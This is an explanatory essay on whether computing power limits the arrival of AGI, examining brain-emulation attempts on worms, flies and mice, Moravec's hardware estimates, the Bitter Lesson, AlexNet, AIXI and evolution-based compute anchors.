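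The supercomputer dates start from Roadrunner, which passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, and assume a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years. The model of firing neurons needs three of these improvements, which take about 11 years and give a date of 2019. Sandberg and Bostrom label the column as the date for a $1 million computer, but Roadrunner cost about $100 million. The dates therefore fit the world's largest machines, and a $1 million machine would follow more than seven years later.

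A form of Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because the compute required depends on whether the builders know which biological details they can leave out. A coarse model needs little compute, but someone has to work out what a whole population of neurons does. A finer model needs more compute but less understanding, since the physics of small parts is simpler. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expected that the first emulations might run at a finer level than later ones. As in the substitution model, extra compute would make up for missing knowledge. But a finer model also needs finer measurements of the brain, which faster computers can't provide.

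In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that a shortage of computing power for real-time simulation, and of money for large scanning facilities, was most likely to hold back brain emulation. They thought human emulation should be possible before mid-century if simulating the voltages and currents in neurons captured enough detail. They also saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate's brain immediately. Computers have been fast enough to simulate small animals' brains for many years, so these animals offer a test of whether computing power is the main limit.

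### The worm that nobody has emulated

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986 biologists published its connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections, after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, note that a home computer now has enough speed and memory to simulate the worm. Yet forty years after the map was published, nobody has simulated the worm's full behaviour.

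OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl. Its neurons drive the body, but the body sends no sensory signals back. The builders had a map of the worm's wiring but few recordings of its neurons' electrical activity. Scientists had measured only some of the worm's ion channels, the pores through which charge enters and leaves a cell, so OpenWorm borrowed values from other species.

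BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, simulates the feedback between a worm's brain, body and surroundings, and its worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons in detail. Its builders compared their models of five neurons with electrical recordings and set the parameters of the others according to each neuron's function. They then adjusted the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The wiring and cell shapes were measured, but most of the numbers that determine how the cells behave come from fitting or analogy.

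The connectome lacks those numbers because it shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another. In 2023 researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release molecules that act beyond the synapse. The worm makes more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no simulation that includes them. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age.

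More recordings would help, but nobody has recorded 90% of the worm's neurons at once. One of the better datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, measured fewer than twice a second in 16-minute sessions. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. If errors keep falling at the same rate as data is added, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Davy Deng, who works on brain emulation at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain.

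The worm may be an unusually bad test. Many of its neurons use graded signals where a mammal's would fire, and it relies heavily on signalling outside the synapses. Few people have tried, either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation of any kind. Unusual biology and a lack of staff may excuse the failure, but neither is a shortage of computing power, and a computer a million times faster would not supply the missing measurements.

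### What the fly's wiring can and cannot do

The fruit fly is a better case for emulation, since most of its neurons fire spikes and its connectome was mapped recently. Hundreds of scientists spent six years mapping the adult brain and published the result in 2024. The map contains about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model with very few assumptions. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires if the total, which decays over time, reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and a prediction from the microscope images determines whether it excites or inhibits. The only free number was the effect of a single synapse, which they set so that the model responded to sugar. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments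 confirmed most of the predictions. The wiring came from measurement, but the electrical properties came from earlier fly models and recordings, and Shiu's team assumed that one set of values would work for every neuron.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video in which a simulated fly walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. Some people called it an uploaded fly, but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes something more modest. The team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body through a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the muscles. The team set by hand how these neurons affected speed and turning, and controllers trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. The simulated visual system had little effect on what the fly did.

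Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* responded by asking the field to agree on criteria for success. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, neuroscientists wanted to know how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. *The digital sphinx* responded with a deliberately absurd experiment, which placed a worm's connectome between trained networks and taught the combination to make a fly's body walk. The body walked convincingly, so a lifelike walk is not evidence that the brain model behind it is right. One reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the wiring may have contributed something useful, and another asked for a repeat of the experiment with shuffled wiring.

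Two studies from late 2026 turned the nervous system's signals into movement mainly through fixed rules, without training a decoder. Both use a map of one fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, which The Transmitter describes in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) kept Shiu's values and simulated 172,433 neurons. They set the criteria for success beforehand, then tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour. Seven passed. For example, sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter tastes suppressed it.

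The failures point to information missing from the connectome. When something looms at a fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre fires and triggers a jump. The simulated giant fibre fired too, but the neuron for the jump muscle didn't respond. In a living fly, the two neurons also connect through gap junctions, direct electrical contacts that the connectome doesn't record. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand. In the simulated smell system, any odour activated 68% of the cells that should distinguish between odours, compared with 5–10% in real flies. To get a realistic response, Minnick and colleagues had to reduce one class of connections to 15% of the strength implied by the synapse counts.

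Their most striking result came from putting the network into a simulated body. The simulated fly found its way around walls to 95% of 32 odour sources, but reached only 18% when they shuffled the wiring while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same. This looks like evidence that the wiring contains the ability to navigate.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and found another explanation in a hand-written rule that compared the odour on the fly's left and right and turned the body accordingly. The brain model supplied a single number, which set how strongly the rule made the fly approach or avoid the smell. The rebuilt fly reached 22.8 of the 32 sources on average, fewer than the original. With the rule switched off, it reached 1.9, no better than a random walk. When Muñoz Arias fixed the number at a positive value, flies with shuffled brains reached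 about as many sources as the fly with the intact one. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the rule computes the turn and that their experiment tested the number the brain supplied.

Muñoz Arias also ran the nervous systems of two flies, one female and one male, in simulated bodies. Some functions came from the wiring. Both flies extended their mouthparts to sugar and resisted pushes on a leg, and their leg circuits produced a rhythm in a simplified version of the model. Neither could stand or walk on six legs, and in free flight both tipped over within about a quarter of a second. Sustained flight needed a separately trained controller, which the nervous system could steer. Muñoz Arias suggests that synapse counts are a poor substitute for connection strengths, that the model lacks chemical signals and most gap junctions, and that the simulated body may move differently from a real one.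 A faster computer wouldn't fix any of these problems. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can already simulate an insect-sized nervous system.

### Mouse and human brains on the largest machines

Compute might start to matter with mammals. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) reports that it has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The simulation belongs to the voltage-and-current level because it follows the flow of ions through many compartments of each neuron.

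GeekWire reports that the researchers took their data from two Allen Institute databases, one of cell types and one of connections. No one has mapped a mouse's whole cortex. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, so the model's individual connections can't come from one animal's wiring diagram. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state. The run showed that a computer can handle a model of this size and detail, but it didn't test whether the model behaves like a mouse. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, told GEN that the run was a technical feat and "only the first step". His long-term goal is to model the whole brain, and eventually a human one.

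Even so, the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, roughly 4,000 to 40,000 times as many as the simulated cortex. If the computation needed grows in proportion, simulating a human brain at this level in real time would take between about 120,000 and 1.2 million Fugakus, with a combined rated speed of 5 × 10²² to 5 × 10²³ FLOP/s. A simulation never uses all of a machine's rated speed, so the number of operations actually performed would be lower. By this rough check, though, the 10²² FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 looks slightly optimistic as a guide to the machine someone would have to buy.

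According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have used supercomputers and large clusters of graphics processors to run simulations approaching the scale of the human brain, with simplified neurons, as tests of feasibility. The largest human brain sample mapped in detail is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Almost all the wiring in a human-scale simulation must therefore come from statistical rules or guesses. Such a simulation measures how quickly the machine can pass signals between billions of simulated cells, but it doesn't test whether those cells could think.

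Speed in FLOP/s is also a poor guide to what the machines can simulate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain made of fairly simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one high-end AI chip can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory. The chip has only 288 gigabytes, so the simulation would need four to seven of them. For a human brain at the firing-neuron level, the 8,000 terabytes in Sandberg and Bostrom's table would fill about 28,000 such chips. The chips must exchange signals constantly, and the connections between them are slower than the chips themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and these connections as the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains. A new machine with more FLOP/s but the same memory and connections would help much less than its speed suggests.

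### Enough compute and no emulation

The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022, three years after the date in the supercomputer column. A program that updates connections only when signals arrive would need no more than that speed, even with the missing factor of ten restored. The hardware forecast was therefore quite good, but nobody is close to emulating a human, a mouse or even a worm.

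Sandberg and Bostrom's dates were the earliest at which the hardware would suffice, so this doesn't refute them. They also said that scanning would be the hardest part to forecast, because few people worked on it and it had no mass market to fund it, as processors do. But they did expect computing power to be among the main obstacles, and for the firing-neuron model it no longer is. Anyone who started in 2008 to move their AGI date whenever supercomputers improved would have been following the requirement that was easiest to meet.

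Brain mapping is much further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost $16,500 in the original project to map a worm's neurons and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing 10¹¹ human neurons would cost $10 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of larval zebrafish. The cost per neuron would have to fall another 10,000-fold for the project to cost $1 billion. The images would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. According to the McGovern Institute, researchers expect mapping the mouse brain, which has about a thousandth as many synapses, to take another 10 to 15 years.

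A complete map of a human brain would still have to be translated into a model that runs. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon record every neuron in a mammal's brain, because physical limits restrict what instruments can measure in living tissue. They propose learning how a cell's structure and molecules determine its behaviour in worms, fish and flies, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. This would require a good theory of neurons, though not a theory of intelligence, and the fly results show that the current theory of neurons is inadequate. Emulation therefore also depends on new ideas, but researchers can test them on small animals.

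Supporters of this view can reply that computing power will become the limit once the data exist. This is plausible if the model must include voltages and currents. The largest machines are still several orders of magnitude short of running a human brain at that level, and the gap is larger if chemistry matters. A brain map might then sit unused for years until a computer can run it.

A shortage of compute can also slow research long before anyone tries to simulate a human brain. To find unknown connection strengths, researchers run a model, compare it with recordings, change the values and run it again. Suppose the mouse team wanted to try 1,000 sets of values and simulate ten minutes of activity with each. At 32 times slower than real time, this would occupy all of Fugaku for about seven months, and 1,000 tries is very few for a model with billions of connections. Testing whether a simulated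 mouse remembers something for a day would take 32 days.

Even the fly studies would benefit from more runs. Muñoz Arias judged whether a behaviour depended on the wiring by comparing the real network with shuffled ones, usually five of each type. If the wiring made no difference, the real network would still give the highest or lowest result one time in three. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 39 shuffled networks. Computing power also helps with the mapping, because AI software now traces most neurons and people correct its mistakes. The newest methods have cut some important types of error by a factor of ten or more.

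These are good reasons to expect faster computers to speed up the research, but compute isn't the main constraint today. Trying more values helps only if there are enough recordings to show which values are right, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe current models as severely short of data. Researchers have the best data on the worm and the fly, and have had plenty of computing power to simulate them, but still lack a complete emulation of either.

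The effect on a timeline depends on whether the hardware, the map, or the knowledge to turn the map into a model comes last. Suppose the voltage-and-current level is enough and the hardware arrives in 2033, as the supercomputer trend implied. A one-time hundredfold gain would bring that date forward by about seven years, so the hardware would already be adequate today. But if the mouse map arrives between 2036 and 2041 and the human map later, human emulation comes no sooner. The gain matters more if the model must also track small molecules, since the same trend put that hardware in 2044. Based on the rough check against Fugaku, even the simpler level could take about that long.

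Emulation also sets the date of AGI only if it arrives before any other route. Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake it. A human brain map is unlikely in the first half of the period that most current AGI forecasts cover. A forecaster who thinks AGI will probably come from machine learning should therefore change her date only slightly when a new computer can simulate more neurons.

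## The view that enough computing power will find the design

A developer who can neither invent a design for AGI nor copy the brain could use computers to search for a design. The computers would try a huge number of candidate programs, keep the ones that perform well and build on them. If this works, faster computers would find a design sooner, so hardware can affect the date of AGI long before anyone knows the design.

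### Moravec's case for raw power

*The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) compares AI to early aviation. A weak engine makes an aircraft very hard to design, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers worked out the finer points of lift after gaining some experience with bad aeroplanes. Moravec expected AI to develop in the same way. With far more computing power, researchers could run crude methods that existed only on paper, compare them by experiment and improve the best.

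He estimated that computers were about a million times too slow, based partly on a calculation about vision. He assumed that the human visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to each of ten images a second. That makes 10,000 operations a second on images of a million points. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow.

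*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) replies that a slow computer can still run a good method slowly. The file is stored under the initials of John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if anyone knew a brute-force solution to vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it. The comments express doubt that the ideas of 1976 would be enough even with a billion times the computing power, but they concede that the shortest path to AI may well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

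The concession makes sense if researchers learn by trial and error. Someone can wait two days for one picture, but 1,000 attempts would take about five years, and a machine a million times faster would finish them in under three minutes. Moravec seems to have had this in mind. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled imagining the growing computer as "a platform to evolve the algorithms". In *Ripples and Puddles*, he granted that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

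*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) offers historical evidence for this view. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at around 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Funding had shrunk and more groups shared it, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs then began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country. In 1996 a theorem prover settled a sixty-year-old mathematical conjecture after five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, a task that would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

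Computer chess offers a rough comparison with the rest of AI. Because chess was prestigious, companies lent its programmers their best machines during the decades when other AI researchers had little computing power, and chess programs went from playing very poorly to beating the world champion. This supports Moravec, but chess is also unusually easy to search because it has complete rules and a definite result. His history is stronger evidence that more computing power was necessary for AI than that it was sufficient.

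Moravec also described how extra power can replace insight. The best programs were hand-crafted at 1 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS programs weighed so many possibilities that a learning procedure could set their parameters better than a programmer. Programs that read printed text first used hand-made detectors for parts of letters, and later learned everything from examples. He expected this to continue on conventional chips, and thought humanlike robots would probably arrive without help from quantum computers.

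### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (methods by which a program learns from rewards), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this pattern is general. He wrote that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first and then stops helping. Eventually a more general method overtakes these programs by using far more computation. Sutton's explanation was that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, when its cost falls enormously in slightly more time than a research project takes.

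Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, entrants that used detailed knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that used less of this knowledge and did much more calculation. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only methods that can make discoveries, chiefly search and learning, and not what people have already discovered.

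Sutton picked cases in which a general method won. He didn't count the general methods that failed despite having plenty of computing power, so a forecaster can't use his examples to estimate how often the approach works. His own account of speech recognition also includes a step that hardware doesn't provide: after massive computation became available, "a means was found to put it to good use". By his account, general methods won in Go about 20 years later than in chess.

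DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems the lesson applies to. Sutton's four examples all have a reliable score that is easy to compute. A game has a winner, and a program can compare a transcript or a picture's label with the right answer. Running a company or choosing a research topic has no such score, which may limit where the lesson applies.

### What graphics chips did in 2012

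The best-known case of hardware reviving an old method came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network, later known as AlexNet, had five guesses per photograph and missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Its main methods were decades old. Backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error, had been popular since 1986. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small pattern everywhere in an image, were reading handwritten digits by 1989. The scale was new, and graphics chips made it practical. Manufacturers had designed these chips for video games, but they could do many simple calculations at once, which happened to suit neural networks. Researchers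 call this kind of luck the hardware lottery.

Training took about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, at roughly 4 billion operations per image:

90 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations

Two gaming graphics cards did this in five to six days, while one of Moravec's 1-MIPS machines would have needed more than 10,000 years. So someone in 1990 could have had the whole design on paper and no way to find out that it worked.

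Hardware was only one cause. The contest relied on ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures that paid workers had labelled by hand. Neither the data nor the chips were enough alone. The organisers had offered the data since 2010, but teams with hand-designed features won the first two years, even though programmers had been able to write general software for graphics chips since 2007. The Toronto team also used some newer techniques. A simpler rule for how each artificial neuron responds let a test network learn about six times faster, a gain equivalent to six times the computing power. Switching off random neurons during training kept the network from merely memorising its examples.

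An experiment from 2010 comes closer to isolating the effect of hardware. Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained large but otherwise ordinary networks on handwritten digits, using backpropagation, a graphics card and artificially distorted copies of the images. They reached an error rate of 0.35%, a record at the time. Much more computation made a familiar method competitive with hardly any new theory.

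In both cases people had already invented the method, and running it on the machines showed that it worked. The cases therefore don't show that computing power will find a design nobody has thought of. They do weaken the claim that hardware can't matter while researchers feel they lack ideas, because many researchers felt they lacked ideas about vision in 2007. Some neglected method could likewise work for AGI, and nobody would know until someone ran it on a large enough machine.

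### What unlimited compute would allow

With unlimited computing power, there would be no missing design, because mathematicians have already written one down. It begins with a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. To predict the next item in a sequence, run every possible program and keep those whose output matches the data so far. Give each surviving program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

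weight = 2^(−length in bits)

The method then adds up the weights behind each possible next item. After a long run of 010101, the short program "repeat 01" outweighs the longer ones that print the same digits and then do something else. If any program generates the data, the method's predictions eventually become very accurate.

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this to a general agent called AIXI, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. For each possible action, AIXI runs every program that fits its history so far and calculates the reward each program predicts, assuming good choices later. It averages these predictions using the weights above and takes the action with the highest average. It needs no built-in knowledge of physics, language or chess, because some of the programs describe worlds that contain them.

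No computer can run AIXI exactly. Some programs never finish, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. Hutter's time-bounded version therefore considers only programs up to a chosen length and allows each a fixed number of steps. The number of programs still doubles with every extra bit, so the cost of a single decision is about

steps allowed × 2^(maximum length in bits)

A limit of 1,000 bits is 125 characters, or roughly two lines of text, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible strings of that length. A machine a hundred times faster could extend the search by 6.6 bits, less than one character. If hardware improves 2.5-fold a year, extending the search by another line of 60 characters takes about 360 years of improvement.

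The result therefore proves that some amount of compute is enough, but no machine could ever supply the amount it gives. A forecaster who assigns some probability to "no amount would be enough" can keep that probability if she means no achievable amount. Even with unlimited compute, the designer would still have to make some choices. One is the programming language, which determines which programs count as short. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave badly indefinitely.

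Practical searches avoid exponential growth in the number of attempts by building on partial successes, as Moravec explained in 1976. Suppose a design involves 100 yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination takes about 10³⁰ attempts. If an engineer can settle the choices in ten groups of ten, each group has 1,024 combinations, and the total is about 10,000 attempts. The finished design will probably be less efficient than the best possible one. The method works only if the engineer can tell that one group is right before settling the others, so its usefulness for AGI depends on whether small, detectable improvements can lead to general intelligence.

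### Repeating evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence through variation and selection, which require no understanding. This suggests that a computer that repeated the process on a large enough scale should be able to produce intelligence too.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used evolution as one of six ways to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, which is a different threshold from AGI. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. She assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time and that the average one had about as much computing power as a nematode worm. Together they performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. She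 multiplied this by the time since the first animals with neurons, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

That is 18 orders of magnitude more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead, estimating that about 10²⁵ exist in the world's animals. To simulate a billion years of their activity in one year, a computer would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. (The paper's stated assumptions seem to give 10³⁴ for the lower figure.) Over the year, the published range comes to about 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ FLOP, which includes Cotra's estimate.

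An engineer could skip much of this work. A great deal of natural selection was for disease resistance and other traits unrelated to intelligence. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and selection often favoured animals that matured quickly over clever ones. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and saw no good way to choose among these figures. That range is too wide to yield a date. Saving 25 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's figure to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a gaming card can do in minutes.

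The computation required could also be higher, because Cotra's calculation covers only what happens inside nervous systems. Sempere doubts that it is a real upper limit, since the simulation would also need an environment for the animals. Cotra's figures imply that an average animal's neurons perform about 10,000 FLOP/s. If simulating its body and surroundings took a hundred times as much, the total would be 10⁴³ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom had argued earlier that an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a realistic one and need much less computation.

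Their main objection is that intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. Intelligent beings would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet whether this happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because nobody exists on the other planets to notice the failures. Our own evolution therefore doesn't straightforwardly show that intelligence is easy to evolve. If only one planet in a million succeeds, a computer would have to repeat evolution about a million times, using 10⁴⁷ FLOP in total.

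The strength of this point depends on an unresolved dispute about probability. According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of the group of all observers like them. All evolved observers come from planets where evolution succeeded, so observing that it succeeded on ours is no evidence of how hard it was. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers like them exist. This overwhelmingly favours theories on which evolution is easy, but it also leads to strong conclusions about the universe from almost no evidence, which many people find hard to accept.

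Evidence from other species is less vulnerable to the objection. We could not exist unless intelligence had evolved in our own ancestors, but our existence doesn't depend on whether it evolved in octopuses, whose last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use, and crows and elephants did so independently. These animals, which Moravec also relied on in 1976, make it less likely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal. But they all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so evolving neurons could still have taken luck, and none of them reached human-level intelligence. The argument is therefore strongest for the steps between a simple nervous system and a clever animal.

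### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who works on AI forecasting, asked what people could do with more compute than today's but less than evolution's. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he imagined that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory to match, while ideas developed as they actually did until 2020. A project that used 10²³ FLOP in reality could then use 10³⁵. He proposed five projects that would use this much compute.

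| Project | What the computers would do | What it needs besides compute |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a network the size of a human brain on about 30,000 video games, and on predicting text and images | Games with built-in scores, and the contents of the internet |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a language model nearly a million times larger than GPT-3, then evolve large organisations made of its copies | 10¹⁷ pieces of data, and a way to judge the organisations' work |
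| Crystal Nights | Evolve creatures in a virtual world that favours intelligence | A world rich enough to require intelligence |
| Skunkworks | Design and test machines in very detailed simulations | Accurate physics, often from real experiments |
| Neuromorph | Fill the gaps in a brain scan with plausible guesses and adjust them over 100,000 generations | A scan, and a test of whether the behaviour is improving |

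Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that transformative AI would appear by the end of 2020 in this scenario, and said he would have given 99% if he had not allowed for other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%. He estimated that someone who moves from 50% to 80% should bring Cotra's median forward by about ten years, to around 2040. In a response to *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he said his argument does not assume that anyone will get a trillion times more compute soon. He uses the scenario to estimate how likely it is that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with the ideas of 2020. Later ideas would reduce the amount needed, as in the substitution model.

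The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that Neuromorph should already have worked for a worm. Under Kokotajlo's assumption about the computation each neuron needs, simulating 100 generations of 100 worm brains for a day each would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or $3 of computing. Kokotajlo suggested that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron separately. Shah replied that even a hundred times more computing would cost only $300. Researchers have still not emulated the worm, which supports Shah, although Kokotajlo was hoping for any intelligent behaviour, not a faithful copy.

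A commenter from the aerospace industry made a similar objection to Skunkworks, saying that engineers who model how fuel sloshes in weightlessness often lack good experimental data, and that faster simulation doesn't fix that. Kokotajlo largely agreed. He later put perhaps a 20% chance on language models ceasing to improve with scale before they had been given even six more orders of magnitude of compute, which would probably rule out Amp(GPT-7).

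The post also gives more detail about the size of the projects than about what they would achieve. Nobody knows whether fifty thousand generations would be enough to evolve a competent organisation of language models. Each project is a guess that a known method will keep improving beyond the range where anyone has tried it. Such guesses have mostly proved right for games and language, and mostly wrong for simulating small brains.

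### What the search needs besides compute

Compute can replace data when a program can check its own answers with little computation. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero surpassed its predecessor, AlphaGo, by training only on games against itself. The rules of Go supplied the environment and the winner of each game supplied the training signal, so more computation produced more training data. The same applies to mathematics when software can check proofs, and to much of programming.

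The supply of human-written text, by contrast, is limited. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable public stock was about 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Amp(GPT-7) would need about 300 times as many pieces of data, so most of them would have to come from video, audio or the models themselves. Models can generate unlimited text, but someone or something still has to determine which of it is good.

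Slow feedback further increases the compute needed. Cotra made training compute proportional to what she called the effective horizon, roughly how much experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change has improved its performance. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Going from one second to one year multiplies the compute by about 30 million. Her median estimates for neural networks therefore range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and she named the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty. A sufficiently accurate simulation can shorten the wait. Otherwise the system must learn in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom note that evolving robots in the physical world might take millions of years.

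These limits determine how much sooner a new machine could help researchers find the design. Suppose they would need 20 years on today's computers, six spent waiting for computations and 14 spent thinking, building and collecting data. A machine a hundred times faster would cut the six years to about three weeks, saving almost six years, more than either of the earlier models allowed. A machine a million times faster would save only three more weeks. The real saving would be smaller, because ordinary hardware growth would shorten the six years anyway. If the researchers would have spent 15 of the 20 years waiting, the hundredfold gain could save nearly 15 years.

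## Whether the compute AGI needs can be estimated without a design

Forecasters who want a date for AGI have to estimate how much compute it will need before anyone has built it, whether it turns out to be a program written from insight, a copied brain or a program found by search. Most have started from the human brain, the only general intelligence they can measure. Moravec did this in the early 1970s and kept revising his estimate until the late 1990s, and enough time has passed to check it.

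### Moravec's estimate and what happened

Moravec first compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits, which gave about 10¹² operations a second. In the 1980s he turned to the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the steps. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes:

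10⁶ patches × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. The neuron counts in the 1998 chapter, 10¹¹ for the brain and 10⁸ for the retina, would give only 10¹². The estimate therefore depends heavily on the scaling method and the neuron counts used.

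Moravec's *Mind Children* projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Later writers have often taken 2010 as his date for AGI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) does so, and adds that in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Moravec himself remembers a more cautious prediction, that a $10,000 computer would have the necessary power by about 2020 or 2030.

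Hardware reached the predicted speeds on time or early. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Several machines passed 10¹³ in the early 2000s, including one that Virginia Tech built in 2004 from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) lists a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 and performed 10¹⁴ operations a second, ten times what Moravec had expected for that price.

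AGI did not arrive with that much compute. Moravec's 10¹³ may still be enough, because he was estimating what it takes to run a finished program, and nobody had one. But his calculation left out the compute needed to produce the program. Developers now produce AI programs by training them, which takes far more compute than running them. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec had partly anticipated this by 1998, when he expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own processors.

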